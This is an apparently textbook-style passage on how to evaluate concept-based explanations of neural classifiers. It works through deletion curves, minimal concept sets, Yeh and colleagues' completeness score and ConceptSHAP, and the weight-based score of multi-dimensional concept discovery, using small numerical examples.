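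A set can also score well because it leaves out a concept. If an autoencoder misses c2, its reconstruction starts at an output of 4, and deleting c1 and then grass gives 4, 0, 0. The normalised area is 0.25, slightly better than the full set's 0.28, even though a third of the output was missing from the start. Matching the number of dimensions doesn't solve this, so one should also report how much of the original output the reconstruction preserves.

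Fel and colleagues tested eight scores on ten ImageNet classes and found that all three measures generally improved towards the end of a ResNet50. That fits the theorem, since the later layers are closer to the linear case. But each block of the network had its own concepts, so the trend may partly reflect better concepts rather than better scores.

A flat stretch at the end of a curve is only weak evidence of unused concepts, as in Vielhaben and colleagues' image deletions. Deleting the low-ranked concepts first is more informative. In the example, this order gives 6, 6, 4, 0, and the flat first step shows that removing grass doesn't change the output while the other concepts are present. The length of this flat stretch is the number of low-ranked concepts one can remove together without changing the output.

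### Searching for minimal sets

A curve removes or adds concepts in one order, whereas Canizales and colleagues search directly for minimal sets of concepts. They call a minimal sufficient set an *abductive explanation*, and a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction a *contrastive explanation*. A minimal set contains no unnecessary concept, but another minimal set may have fewer concepts.

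If the model in the ship example predicts "ship" whenever the output is above 2.5, wavy ocean alone is sufficient, and so is calm ocean alone. The only minimal contrastive set is the two kinds of ocean, since erasing both lowers the output to 2. The best deletion order starts with the hull, and the prediction changes only after all three concepts are deleted. When concepts are inserted in the same order, the model predicts "ship" once the hull and wavy ocean are present. Neither set is minimal, because the hull is unnecessary in both.

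The search uses the fact that every sufficient set must share a concept with every contrastive set. Otherwise one could erase the contrastive set while leaving the sufficient set intact, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. For the ship picture, the search goes like this:

1. Start by keeping no concepts. The prediction changes, so the set of all three is contrastive. Try dropping concepts from it one at a time. The hull can go, but neither kind of ocean can, which leaves {wavy, calm}.
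2. Choose a set that shares a concept with {wavy, calm}, such as {wavy}, and keep only that. The output is 3, so {wavy} is sufficient.
3. Choose another set that shares a concept with {wavy, calm} but doesn't contain {wavy}. This gives {calm}, which is also sufficient.
4. No other candidates remain, so the search has found every minimal set.

The hull belongs to none of these sets, so adding or removing it doesn't change the prediction, whichever other concepts are present. But it contributes 2 to the logit and comes first in the best deletion order. A concept can therefore affect a class's score without affecting which class the network predicts.

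Checking one set of concepts at a time assumes that restoring a concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. A set is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same with every combination of the other concepts, and 300 concepts have far too many combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues checked the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to the most widely applicable sufficient sets. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the classifier and the class, so many of these sets are sufficient only when nearly all the other concepts are removed. The contrastive sets don't depend on the assumption, since Canizales and colleagues prove that the simpler check finds the same minimal contrastive sets without it.

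The sets also depend on how one erases a concept. One of their three methods makes the smallest change to the activation that brings its dot product with the erased concept to zero and keeps its dot products with the other concepts the same. In the running example, erasing c1 this way changes the activation to (0, 2.75, 5) and the output to 2.75, whereas setting the amount of c1 to zero gave an output of 2 and projection gave 0.8. With a threshold of 2.5, c1 would be necessary under those two methods but not under this one. Another of their methods rebuilds the activation from a few concepts. In VGG19, an older image classifier, the rebuilding alone often changed the prediction, so they left this method out for VGG19.

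In most of the cases tested, ten or fewer minimal sets covered every image that the model had classified the same way, and sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger ones. Some of the sets that covered many images are strange, such as {fairy} and {coal} for satellite pictures of annual crops.

The concepts in this study came from a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in the same space, turned each word into a vector. The classifier seems unlikely to use the concept of fairies to recognize farmland. The vector for "fairy" may instead overlap with a direction that the classifier uses for something else.

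## Completeness measured by decoding predictions from concept scores

A discovery method can return concepts that all affect the output and still miss most of what the model relies on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed a *completeness score*, which measures how much of a model's behaviour a set of concepts accounts for. To compute it, one trains a small network to predict the right answers from the concept scores alone and compares its accuracy with the model's. Unlike a deletion curve, this method doesn't remove anything from the model's activations. A later definition uses the final layer's weights instead of the small network.

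### Calculating the score

The method treats the input as a collection of parts, such as patches of an image or short stretches of text, each with its own activation. In VGG16, an image classifier, the fifth convolutional layer turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 activations of 512 numbers each, and each activation depends on a 164 × 164 pixel square. The concepts are m unit vectors. As before, h computes the activations and g turns them into the output.

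1. Scale each part's activation to length 1 and take its dot product with every concept.
2. Set every dot product below a threshold β to zero. A high value means that the part resembles the concept, but Yeh and colleagues consider differences between low values meaningless.
3. Scale each part's list of m values to length 1. All the lists together are the input's *concept scores*, v(x).
4. Train a map r that turns the concept scores back into activations. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units.
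5. Run g on the rebuilt activations with its weights frozen, and adjust r until the predictions are correct as often as possible.

For example, a threshold of 0.2 changes dot products of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0 and 0.3, and scaling then changes these to 0.89, 0 and 0.45. The scaling keeps the proportions but discards the overall strength. With ten concepts, the 25,088 numbers in VGG16's layer become 490 concept scores.

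The completeness score, η, is then

η = (accuracy of g(r(v(x))) − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

Suppose a model distinguishes 50 equally common classes, so guessing has an accuracy of 0.02. If the model's accuracy is 0.90 and the accuracy from the concept scores is 0.75, then η = 0.73/0.88 ≈ 0.83. Subtracting chance matters more when there are few classes. With two equally common classes, guessing has an accuracy of 0.50, and the same model and concept accuracies give η = 0.25/0.40 ≈ 0.63.

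### Correct labels or the model's predictions

The formula counts correct labels, not agreement with the model. In the example with 50 classes, if the model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and the decoder (r followed by g) labels 75 correctly, the two could agree on anywhere from 65 to 85 images with the same completeness score.

| | Both right | Only the model right | Only the decoder right | Both wrong | Agreement |
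|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible agreement | 75 | 15 | 0 | 10 (same wrong answers) | 85% |
| Lowest possible agreement | 65 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 65% |

In the second row, the decoder doesn't reproduce any of the model's mistakes. This is a serious gap if the purpose is to explain those mistakes. If they come from a shortcut, such as a watermark, a set of concepts without the watermark could make the decoder more accurate than the model and raise the score above 1.

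*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the correct label with the model's own prediction. In its example, a model decides on loans, and whether the applicant eventually repaid is irrelevant to whether the applicant's profession affected the decision. With this change, the model's accuracy in the formula becomes 1, and the scores for the two rows of the table are 0.85 and 0.64 instead of 0.83 each.

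### What the trained map can hide

Using the model's predictions makes the score depend on the model's behaviour, but a high score still doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. In the running example, g multiplies the activation by the weights (2, 1, 0), so the grass concept, c3 = (0, 0, 1), contributes nothing to the output. Suppose the model predicts "zebra" when the output is above 3, and that grass appears in every picture it calls a zebra and in no others.

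If the set contains only grass, the map r can learn to produce the activation (3, 0, 0) when the grass score is high and (0, 0, 0) when it is zero, in effect translating grass into c1. The frozen g turns these activations into outputs of 6 and 0, so the decoder reproduces every prediction and the set gets a completeness score of 1. But if we keep only the grass in one of the original activations, we get (0, 0, 5) and an output of 0, so the model no longer predicts "zebra".

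Yeh and colleagues keep g in the calculation partly so that the score takes the model's architecture and weights into account. But as long as g assigns at least one activation to each class, a flexible enough r can predict the class from the concept scores and output an activation that g assigns to that class, whatever g does with real activations. The frozen g therefore constrains the result only to the extent that r is too small or too poorly trained to do this. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), describes the accuracy in the numerator as that of the best possible classifier given only the concept scores.

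A low score is more informative. If the model's predictions depended only on the concept scores, some map would recover the predictions, so if even the best map fails, the model must be using information the scores leave out. That information may still belong to one of the concepts, because the threshold and the scaling discard some of the information about each concept. A low score can also result from poor training of r, so it helps to try a larger map before concluding that concepts are missing.

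The score is more practical than deletion tests because it doesn't require editing images. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar compare it to removing features and then retraining part of the model. Retraining addresses the off-distribution problem because r learns to produce activations that g can classify. But it also means that the score measures what a new component could do with the concepts rather than what the model does with them.

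Correlations in the data therefore raise a concept's score. The same review mentions a method that removes a confounder's information from each concept, and notes that the resulting concepts may never be fully complete because the input may contain other predictive information. Even a random direction carries some information about the class, and Kumar and Ahuja based a test of such scores on this weakness.

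### A closed form for binary concepts

Feng and colleagues prove that no training is necessary when there is one concept that is either present or absent and the model makes a yes-or-no prediction. Let c be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let p be 1 if the model predicts the class and −1 if it doesn't. The highest possible agreement between the decoder and the model is

½ + ½ × [Pr(c = 1) × |E(p | c = 1)| + Pr(c = −1) × |E(p | c = −1)|],

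where E(p | c = 1) is the average prediction over the inputs that contain the concept. The decoder sees only whether the concept is present, so the best it can do is to give the model's more common prediction in each case. If the average prediction is e, the more common one makes up (1 + |e|)/2 of the cases.

For example, suppose that 40 of 100 pictures contain grass.

| | Model predicts "zebra" | Model predicts "not zebra" | Average prediction |
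|---|---|---|---|
| Grass (40 pictures) | 36 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No grass (60 pictures) | 12 | 48 | −0.6 |

The formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84. This matches a direct count, because guessing "zebra" whenever there is grass agrees with the model on 36 + 48 = 84 pictures. With chance at 0.5, the completeness score is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

The formula uses only how often grass and the prediction occur together, so the result is 0.68 whether g gives grass a large weight or none. Feng and colleagues present this as an advantage because such measures are quick to compute and don't require access to the inside of the model. They apply closely related measures to a random forest, which has no hidden layers.

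The completeness score also depends on the baseline. Suppose the model predicts "zebra" for 90% of the pictures with grass and 90% of those without. Grass then gives no information about the prediction, but the best agreement is still 0.9, because always answering "zebra" matches the model 90% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5 for chance, the completeness score is 0.8. Setting the baseline to the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, here 0.9, avoids this problem by making the score 0.

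Feng and colleagues interpret the completeness score as a measure of sufficiency and TCAV as a measure of necessity. They define both terms by frequency. A concept is sufficient for a prediction to the extent that inputs with the concept get that prediction, and necessary to the extent that inputs with that prediction have the concept. Neither definition involves changing the concept inside the model.

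Their proof about TCAV also needs strong assumptions. It covers the average sensitivity at the last layer instead of the share of positive sensitivities, and it requires every input in the class to have an activation almost parallel to the class's weights. The cosine of the angle between the activation and the weights must be at least 0.995 to guarantee that the two measures differ by less than 0.2. In practice, TCAV and frequency can differ widely. In ACE's police van example, asphalt appeared in almost every picture but was not important to the class.

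### XOR and ConceptSHAP

Adding a concept to a set may not change the completeness score unless the set already contains other concepts. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with XOR. The input consists of m independent numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Each number is a concept, and the hidden layer copies the input.

All m concepts together have a completeness score of 1. Any m − 1 of them have a score of 0, because the decoder has to guess the missing number, which determines whether the total is odd or even. If there are ten concepts, a researcher who has found nine would get the same score as one who has found none.

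TCAV can also miss these concepts. For two concepts, we can extend XOR to values between 0 and 1 with the function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, whose rate of change along x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. This rate is positive at (1, 0) and negative at (0, 1), the only two inputs with an output of 1, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for a meaningless direction. Removal works better because changing a 1 to a 0 always flips the output.

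To divide the completeness score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values and call the result *ConceptSHAP*. The importance of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i. Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four conditions at once:

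- The values add up to the completeness score of the full set.
- Two concepts that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- A concept that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If one combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the importance values combine in the same way.

For two-concept XOR, there are only two orders. Adding c1 first raises the score from 0 to 0, and adding it second raises it from 0 to 1, so

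s₁ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

By symmetry, c2 also gets ½.

Two copies of one concept that predicts everything would get the same values.

| | Score of c1 alone | Score of c2 alone | Score of both | ConceptSHAP of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Two copies of one concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Removing either of two concepts sharply lowers the completeness score when the prediction is their XOR, but has no effect when they are copies of each other. ConceptSHAP's averaging can hide this difference, so it is useful to also report the score with each concept left out.

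Calculating ConceptSHAP values exactly requires the completeness score of every subset of the concepts. The 53 concepts in one of their experiments have about nine quadrillion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression. They also defined a version for each class, which uses the decoder's accuracy on only that class's images. The overall ConceptSHAP values are averages of the class values, weighted by the number of images in each class.

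### Training concepts to be complete

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. They train the concept vectors and the map r together to maximise the probability of the correct labels, and add two terms to the objective to make the concepts easier to interpret. One term rewards closeness between each concept and the patches that most resemble it, and the other penalises similarity between concepts.

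Unlike clustering and PCA, this search involves g, but it still rewards any concept that helps r predict the label, including grass in the zebra example. The method's high completeness scores also result partly from its settings, because the paper recommends making the interpretability terms as strong as possible while keeping the score high, usually above 0.95.

PCA can be optimal for completeness, but only under strict conditions. Yeh and colleagues prove that its first m directions maximise a squared-error version of the score if there is one activation per input, r is linear, the model fits every label perfectly and g preserves distances. If g preserves distances, a small error in rebuilding the activation can cause only a small error in the output. Real networks don't preserve distances, and neither does g in the running example, where its output doesn't depend on grass at all.

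### Five relevant shapes out of fifteen

Yeh and colleagues built a set of images in which they knew which concepts determined the labels. Each of 15 different shapes had a one-half probability of appearing in an image, in a random colour and position. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended on only five of the shapes. For instance, one label was "yes" if exactly one of two particular shapes was present. They trained a network on 48,000 images, and it reached an accuracy of 0.999.

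The design gives strong evidence about which shapes the network used. The shapes were independent and only five determined the labels, so the other ten gave no information about the labels. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must therefore have used those five.

Each method returned five concepts from the last convolutional layer. Twenty people saw the ten closest patches for each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each person judged two methods, and each method had eight judges. ACE appears in two versions because the original cuts images into irregular segments, while the other methods use regular patches.

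| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Concepts on which people gave the most common answer (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE with segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Trained for completeness | 5.0 | 5.0 |

People agreed about most of the concepts from every method, but only the concepts trained for completeness covered all five relevant shapes. ACE's five concepts covered three. Two of them showed the same shape, which counts only once, so duplication explains one of the two missing shapes. The other could be missing because of another duplicate or because a concept showed an irrelevant shape. The result therefore does not show that two of ACE's concepts were coherent but unused.

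Both kinds of failure occurred among the other methods. One k-means concept was unrelated to the five relevant shapes, and one PCA concept showed two shapes at once. The k-means one is probably a coherent concept with no influence on the output, since people mostly agreed on what the k-means concepts showed.

K-means and PCA, which ignore the output, found more relevant shapes than ACE, which ranks its clusters by TCAV. This may be because the last layer of such an accurate network contains little information about the irrelevant shapes. TCAV also handles XOR poorly, which may have contributed because 5 of the 15 labels involve XOR. But every relevant shape also affects at least one label without XOR, so this can't be the whole explanation.

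The test favours the method that Yeh and colleagues trained for completeness, because it learned from labels that depended on exactly five shapes and had to return five concepts. The test also can't reveal the score's main weakness, because the shapes are independent, so an unused shape never predicts a label. In photographs, grass often predicts an animal even if the network doesn't use it.

The baseline also affects the completeness scores in this experiment. Some labels are "yes" for seven images out of eight, so always giving the more common answer to each label would be right about 64% of the time. With chance set at 50%, a decoder that did this would score about 0.28 without using any information about the shapes.

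### Animal photographs

The second experiment used Inception-V3 and photographs of 50 kinds of animal, which the network classified with an accuracy of 0.9. Yeh and colleagues trained 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. These 53 had higher completeness than the concepts from any other method tested, which is unsurprising because no other method trained its concepts for completeness. Training without the completeness term gave much lower completeness.

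Grass texture was among the most important concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues explain that all these animals appear in prairies. The network may well use grass to recognise them, but ConceptSHAP would also give grass a high value if the network ignored it and only the decoder r used it to predict the network's output. Removing the grass direction from the activations would help to distinguish these cases.

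They also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Ten people saw four images of a concept and had to pick a fifth from three options. They were right 73% of the time for concepts trained for completeness, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, compared with 33% for guessing. Each figure comes from only three concepts and 30 answers, so the comparison is rough. The interpretability terms may account for much of the result, since they reward a concept for having close neighbours.

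### Four concepts for film reviews

The last experiment used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts that together had a completeness score of 0.97. If chance accuracy is 50%, the decoder was right about 89% of the time, almost as often as the network.

The explanation is less compact than "four concepts" makes it seem, because each ten-word part of a review has its own four scores. For a review with 200 parts, r receives 800 numbers. The task also has only two classes, so a rough measure of how positive or negative each part is may be enough to predict the class.

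Yeh and colleagues also tested the effect of adding each concept to the text. They took the 500 phrases closest to the concept, chose five at random and appended them to every test review. The average prediction, where 1 is positive, was 0.516 before anything was added and changed only to 0.498 when they appended five random sentences as a control.

| Concept | Frequent words in its phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after appending |
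|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.901, although they should add up to the completeness score of 0.97. In an exact calculation, the sum is the score of the full set minus the score of the empty set, so the difference would disappear if a decoder with no concepts scored 0.07. With chance at 0.5, that means an accuracy of about 0.53, which could happen if the two classes were slightly unequal in size. The difference could also come from using differently trained decoders for the two results, or from estimating the values by regression, although an exact calculation would have needed only 16 subsets. Rounding is far too small to explain the difference, and errors in the scores of intermediate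 subsets cancel out in an exact calculation.

The appending test intervenes on the input, so it gives more direct evidence of causal use than the completeness score. For all four concepts, the appended phrases moved the prediction in the expected direction and by more than the random sentences did. However, a phrase can express several concepts at once. Words such as "awful" would probably lower the prediction whether or not the network used the direction found for concept 1.

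Concept 1 had the largest effect, lowering the average prediction by 0.413 compared with 0.152 for concept 2, but concept 2 had the higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may add more to the completeness score because it is better at detecting weakly negative sentences, which concept 1 explains poorly.

This is plausible because strongly negative phrases have a large effect wherever one adds them, but they improve the decoder's accuracy only on reviews that contain them and that it would otherwise get wrong. Concept 4 fits the same pattern, with the second-largest effect on the prediction and the lowest ConceptSHAP value. Across all four concepts, the rank correlation between ConceptSHAP and the size of the effect is zero. Four concepts are far too few to establish a general pattern, but here the ConceptSHAP ranking would have been a poor guide to which phrases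 change the prediction most.

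## Completeness measured from the final layer's weights

The decoding-based completeness score can be high for a concept that the network ignores, because the trained map can translate that concept into one the network uses. Vielhaben and colleagues propose a method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), whose score needs no trained map and instead compares the concepts with the weights of the network's final layer. This comparison requires every step after the hidden layer to be linear. Many image classifiers meet this condition at their last hidden layer, because they average its activations over the image and multiply the average by one weight vector per class.

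### Clustering activations by subspace

MCD treats a concept as a subspace, typically with dozens of dimensions, because a single direction may be too narrow. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff found in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) that PCA split basketball shirts, which come in many colours, across several directions. SSCCD, an earlier version of MCD, relied on separate explanation methods to measure how much each concept mattered.

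Ordinary clustering is poorly suited to finding subspaces because it groups activations by distance. In the running example, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 5) both express only grass, but (0, 0, 1) is closer to (1, 0, 0), which expresses none. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, group points differently. A point in a d-dimensional subspace is normally a combination of d other points from that subspace, so they look for the points that best combine to reproduce it. MCD applies this idea to activations:

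1. Take a random sample of activations a₁, …, aₙ from images of one class.
2. Write each activation as a combination of the others, aᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼᵢaⱼ with rᵢᵢ = 0, using few of them. Finding the smallest possible number takes too much computation, so Elhamifar and Vidal minimise the sum of the absolute coefficients instead.
3. Set the similarity of two activations to |rⱼᵢ| + |rᵢⱼ|, and use spectral clustering to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
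4. Run PCA on each cluster and keep the leading directions as the concept's basis. A rule of thumb estimates from the data how many to keep.
5. Put every direction perpendicular to all the concepts into a remainder, the *orthogonal complement*.

For instance, (2, 1, 0) is the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so step 2 links these three activations and leaves out (0, 0, 5). MCD uses a variant of step 2 that handles noise and large samples better. *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering* (2016), which introduced the algorithm for this variant, describes a trade-off between linking only points from the same subspace and linking enough of them to keep each cluster connected.

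### Contributions that add up to the logit

The concepts and the remainder together span the whole layer, so one can split any activation into a part for each concept and a part a⊥ for the remainder. Because the final stage is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

w · a + b = w · a₁ + … + w · aₘ + w · a⊥ + b,

where w holds the class's weights, b is a constant, and aₗ is now the part of the activation that belongs to concept l. In the running example, these are the familiar contributions of 4, 2 and 0 from c1, c2 and grass. Averaging over the image is also linear, so MCD can compute a contribution for each location and draw a heatmap for each concept.

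This sum is correct for any set of subspaces, even random ones, because the remainder includes whatever the concepts miss, so a correct sum is not evidence that the concepts are good. For example, if the set contains only c1, the activation (2.6, 0.8, 5) splits into 2.6c1 and a remainder of (0, 0.8, 5), which contribute 5.2 and 0.8. The contribution of c1 rises from 4 to 5.2 only because c2 was removed from the set.

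The contributions can also be ambiguous within a single set. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concepts share a direction, but this doesn't guarantee a unique split. Suppose the set also contains c4 = (0, 1, 0). No two of c1, c2 and c4 share a direction, yet the activation equals both 2c1 + 1c2 + 5c3 and 2.6c1 + 0.8c4 + 5c3, so c1 contributes either 4 or 5.2. The split is unique only if no direction in one concept is a combination of directions in the others. *Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering* (2021) distinguishes independent subspaces, which meet this condition, from subspaces that are only disjoint.

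Kumar and Ahuja object that the remainder is uninterpretable and that the explanation doesn't show it to the user. They tested MCD without the remainder on a ResNet-50 that distinguishes 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. The top class stayed the same for 99.4% of images, but on average 43% of the probability moved to different classes. MCD finds each class's concepts on images of that class, so dropping the remainder probably removes more from the logits of the wrong classes, which may partly explain why the top class rarely changed.

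### Scoring the weights

To score a set of concepts for a class, MCD splits the weight vector instead of an activation. If w⊥ is the part of w that lies outside the span of the concepts, the completeness score is

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

In the running example, w = (2, 1, 0), which has a squared length of 5.

| Set | Part of w outside the set | Squared length of that part | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c1} | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
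| {c2} | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| {c1, c2} | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| {c3} (grass) | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0 |

The main advantage of using the weights is that grass scores 0 even in the earlier case where it perfectly predicted "zebra" and had a decoding-based score of 1.

A score of 1 doesn't mean that the model uses every concept in the set. Adding grass to {c1, c2} leaves the score at 1, because a larger span can never cover less of w. The score also doesn't depend on how the concepts divide up their span. Replacing c2 with c4 leaves the score at 1 but changes the two contributions from 4 and 2 to 5.2 and 0.8. Similarly, in a real network, Vielhaben and colleagues' variant with perpendicular concepts needed as many concepts and dimensions as standard MCD to reach a given score, but only its first concept had much effect in the concept-flipping experiment.

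In the extreme case, the only concept is the weight vector itself. Its completeness score is 1 with a single dimension, but the user learns only that the class's output rises when the activation moves in the direction that raises it.

### Random subspaces also score above zero

A random subspace with d of a layer's F dimensions scores d/F on average. We can scale w to length 1 and choose perpendicular axes so that the first d span the subspace. The squares of w's F coordinates then add up to 1, and because the subspace is random, each square averages 1/F. The score is the sum of the first d squares, so it averages d/F. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, a random subspace of 1,024 dimensions scores about 0.5, so a score means little unless one also knows how many dimensions the subspace has.

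Vielhaben and colleagues measured how many concepts each method needed to reach a score of 0.5 in ResNet50v2, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 numbers. The first two numeric columns are averages over ten ImageNet classes, and the last two are approximate values derived from those averages.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Average score of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
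| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.10 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 0.07 |

All three methods do far better than random subspaces. Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD, but PCA needs about 30% fewer dimensions. MCD therefore has the advantage of grouping the dimensions into a few concepts, but it doesn't cover the weights more efficiently. This comparison doesn't test whether people understand one 44-dimensional concept more easily than 44 separate directions.

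The d/F baseline is probably too easy to beat. Each training step changes the weights by a combination of activations, so w should lie mostly in the directions where activations are large. PCA and clustering find those same directions. Suppose the activations and w both lie within 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. A random 212-dimensional subspace of those 500 dimensions would score 0.42 on average, which makes a score of 0.5 much less impressive. A stricter control would draw its random subspaces from the directions the activations occupy.

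Differences in layer size also make scores hard to compare between networks. With five concepts for the beach wagon class, the score was 0.89 in ResNet50, 0.84 in Swin-T (a vision transformer) and 0.49 in ResNet50v2. Swin-T's last hidden layer has 768 numbers, fewer than those of the other two networks. If each concept had 44 dimensions, a random subspace as large as all five concepts together would score 0.29 in Swin-T and 0.11 in the other two.

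The gap between the two ResNets is harder to explain away because the models differ only in training. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts in ResNet50v2 scored lower than three in ResNet50, even though they covered far more dimensions. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer training procedure produced a richer set of features.

Grobrügge and colleagues report scores of 0.65 to 0.79 for their segment-based version, HU-MCD, but not how many dimensions the clusters span. The police van class had the most clusters (20) and the highest score, and the airliner class had the fewest clusters (11) and the lowest score. The extra dimensions that come with more clusters could alone produce this pattern. If each cluster had 44 dimensions, random subspaces would score 0.43 for police vans and 0.24 for airliners.

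### Where a concept appears and where it contributes

MCD produces two maps of each concept for an image. The activation map shows how strongly each location expresses the concept, and the relevance map shows how much the concept contributes to the logit at each location. Vielhaben and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.45 between the activation maps and the positive parts of the relevance maps in ResNet50v2, over the test images of the ten classes.

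They present this as a sanity check, since a concept should contribute most where the network expresses it strongly. But a correlation of 0.45 is modest, explaining only about 20% of the variance. Some of the correlation is automatic, because a concept contributes nothing where it is absent. Leaving out the negative contributions probably raises the figure too, since a strongly expressed concept can lower the logit.

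The two maps can differ because the final layer can give different weights to different directions within a concept that has more than one dimension. Suppose one concept spans both c1 and grass. A patch with the activation (0, 0, 5) expresses it strongly but contributes nothing, while a patch with (2, 0, 0) expresses it less than half as strongly and contributes 4. If a concept has only one dimension, a patch's contribution is always proportional to how strongly it expresses the concept, so the maps can't differ in this way.

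A heatmap of where a concept appears is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the image affect the output through that concept. But the correlation compares locations within images and doesn't measure what share of concepts contribute little everywhere. In the police van picture that Vielhaben and colleagues examine in detail, all five concepts contributed positively, including one that seemed to represent buildings, but the two covering the van's windows and markings dominated.

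### Limits of the score

The score depends on the weights but not on whether activations vary along the directions it covers. A layer with two numbers is enough for a counterexample:

- The weights are w = (10, 1), and every input produces an activation of the form (0, x).
- The concept (1, 0) scores 0.99 and never contributes anything, while (0, 1) scores 0.01 and determines the whole output.

MCD is unlikely to return (1, 0), because PCA selects directions along which the activations vary. The opposite error seems more likely. A set of concepts can cover everything that affects the output and still score poorly, because w also has large components along directions in which the activations don't vary. One could correct for this by replacing |w⊥|² and |w|² with the variances of w⊥ · a and w · a over real inputs. The two concepts would then score 0 and 1.

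The score also concerns a single class's logit, whereas the prediction depends on the differences between logits. Adding (0, 0, 10) to every class's weights in the running example would raise all the logits equally, so the probabilities would stay the same. But the score for grass would rise from 0 to 100/105, or about 0.95. Scoring the difference between two classes' weight vectors avoids this problem.

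The score omits concepts that matter only in earlier layers. For example, a network might use the concept of asphalt in an early layer to help recognise a police van, then pass on only the result. Asphalt would have no weight in the final layer, although removing it from the early layer would change the prediction.

Vielhaben and colleagues suggest extending MCD to earlier layers by approximating the rest of the network with a linear function around each input. The obvious replacement for w is the gradient. But the gradient varies between inputs, so a class would no longer have a single score. The gradient can also miss large effects. If g caps the output at 4, the gradient at the example's activation is zero, and the score becomes 0/0.

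Grobrügge and colleagues leave this extension to future work. In *Beyond Scalars* (2024), Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues study the intermediate layers of vision transformers, but they say the assumption that concepts are linear is controversial and hard to verify. They define concepts as manifolds, which can be curved, and use them to compare networks instead of scoring completeness. A curved manifold has no orthogonal complement, so the weight-based score doesn't carry over directly.

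*Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) applies MCD to SigLIP, a pair of networks that encode images and text. SigLIP has no class weights, so w comes from a probe trained to locate a type of object. The contributions therefore add up to the probe's output and show what the probe uses, not what SigLIP uses. In one photograph, one concept covered a bicycle, but the probe's evidence for "vehicle" came from a different concept, which covered the rider and the ground.

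## Checking the scores with random concepts and known effects

Researchers can test a completeness score by applying it to meaningless concepts, which should score badly. They can also test whether a method correctly estimates each concept's effect by using data in which the true effect is known. Several popular scores and methods have failed one test or the other.

### Why random concepts can score well

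A random direction in a hidden layer has no meaning, but the activation's dot product with it still varies with the input. In the running example, suppose zebra pictures have activations near (2.6, 0.8, 5) and outputs near 6, while other pictures have activations near (0.6, 0.8, 1) and outputs near 2. The random direction (−0.48, 0.6, 0.64) gives a score of about 2.4 for zebra pictures and 0.8 for the others. A decoder can turn these scores into activations for which g gives all the original predictions, as with grass in the earlier zebra example.

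Several random directions together preserve even more information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses random projections to simulate a network's concept scores, and notes that these probably preserve the relative distances between data points. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. When the squared distance between two activations is estimated from k random directions, the typical relative error is about √(2/k), or 14% for 100 directions, however large the layer is. The last layer of a good classifier keeps the classes well apart, so they often remain distinguishable despite an error of this size.

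### Surrogate Faithfulness

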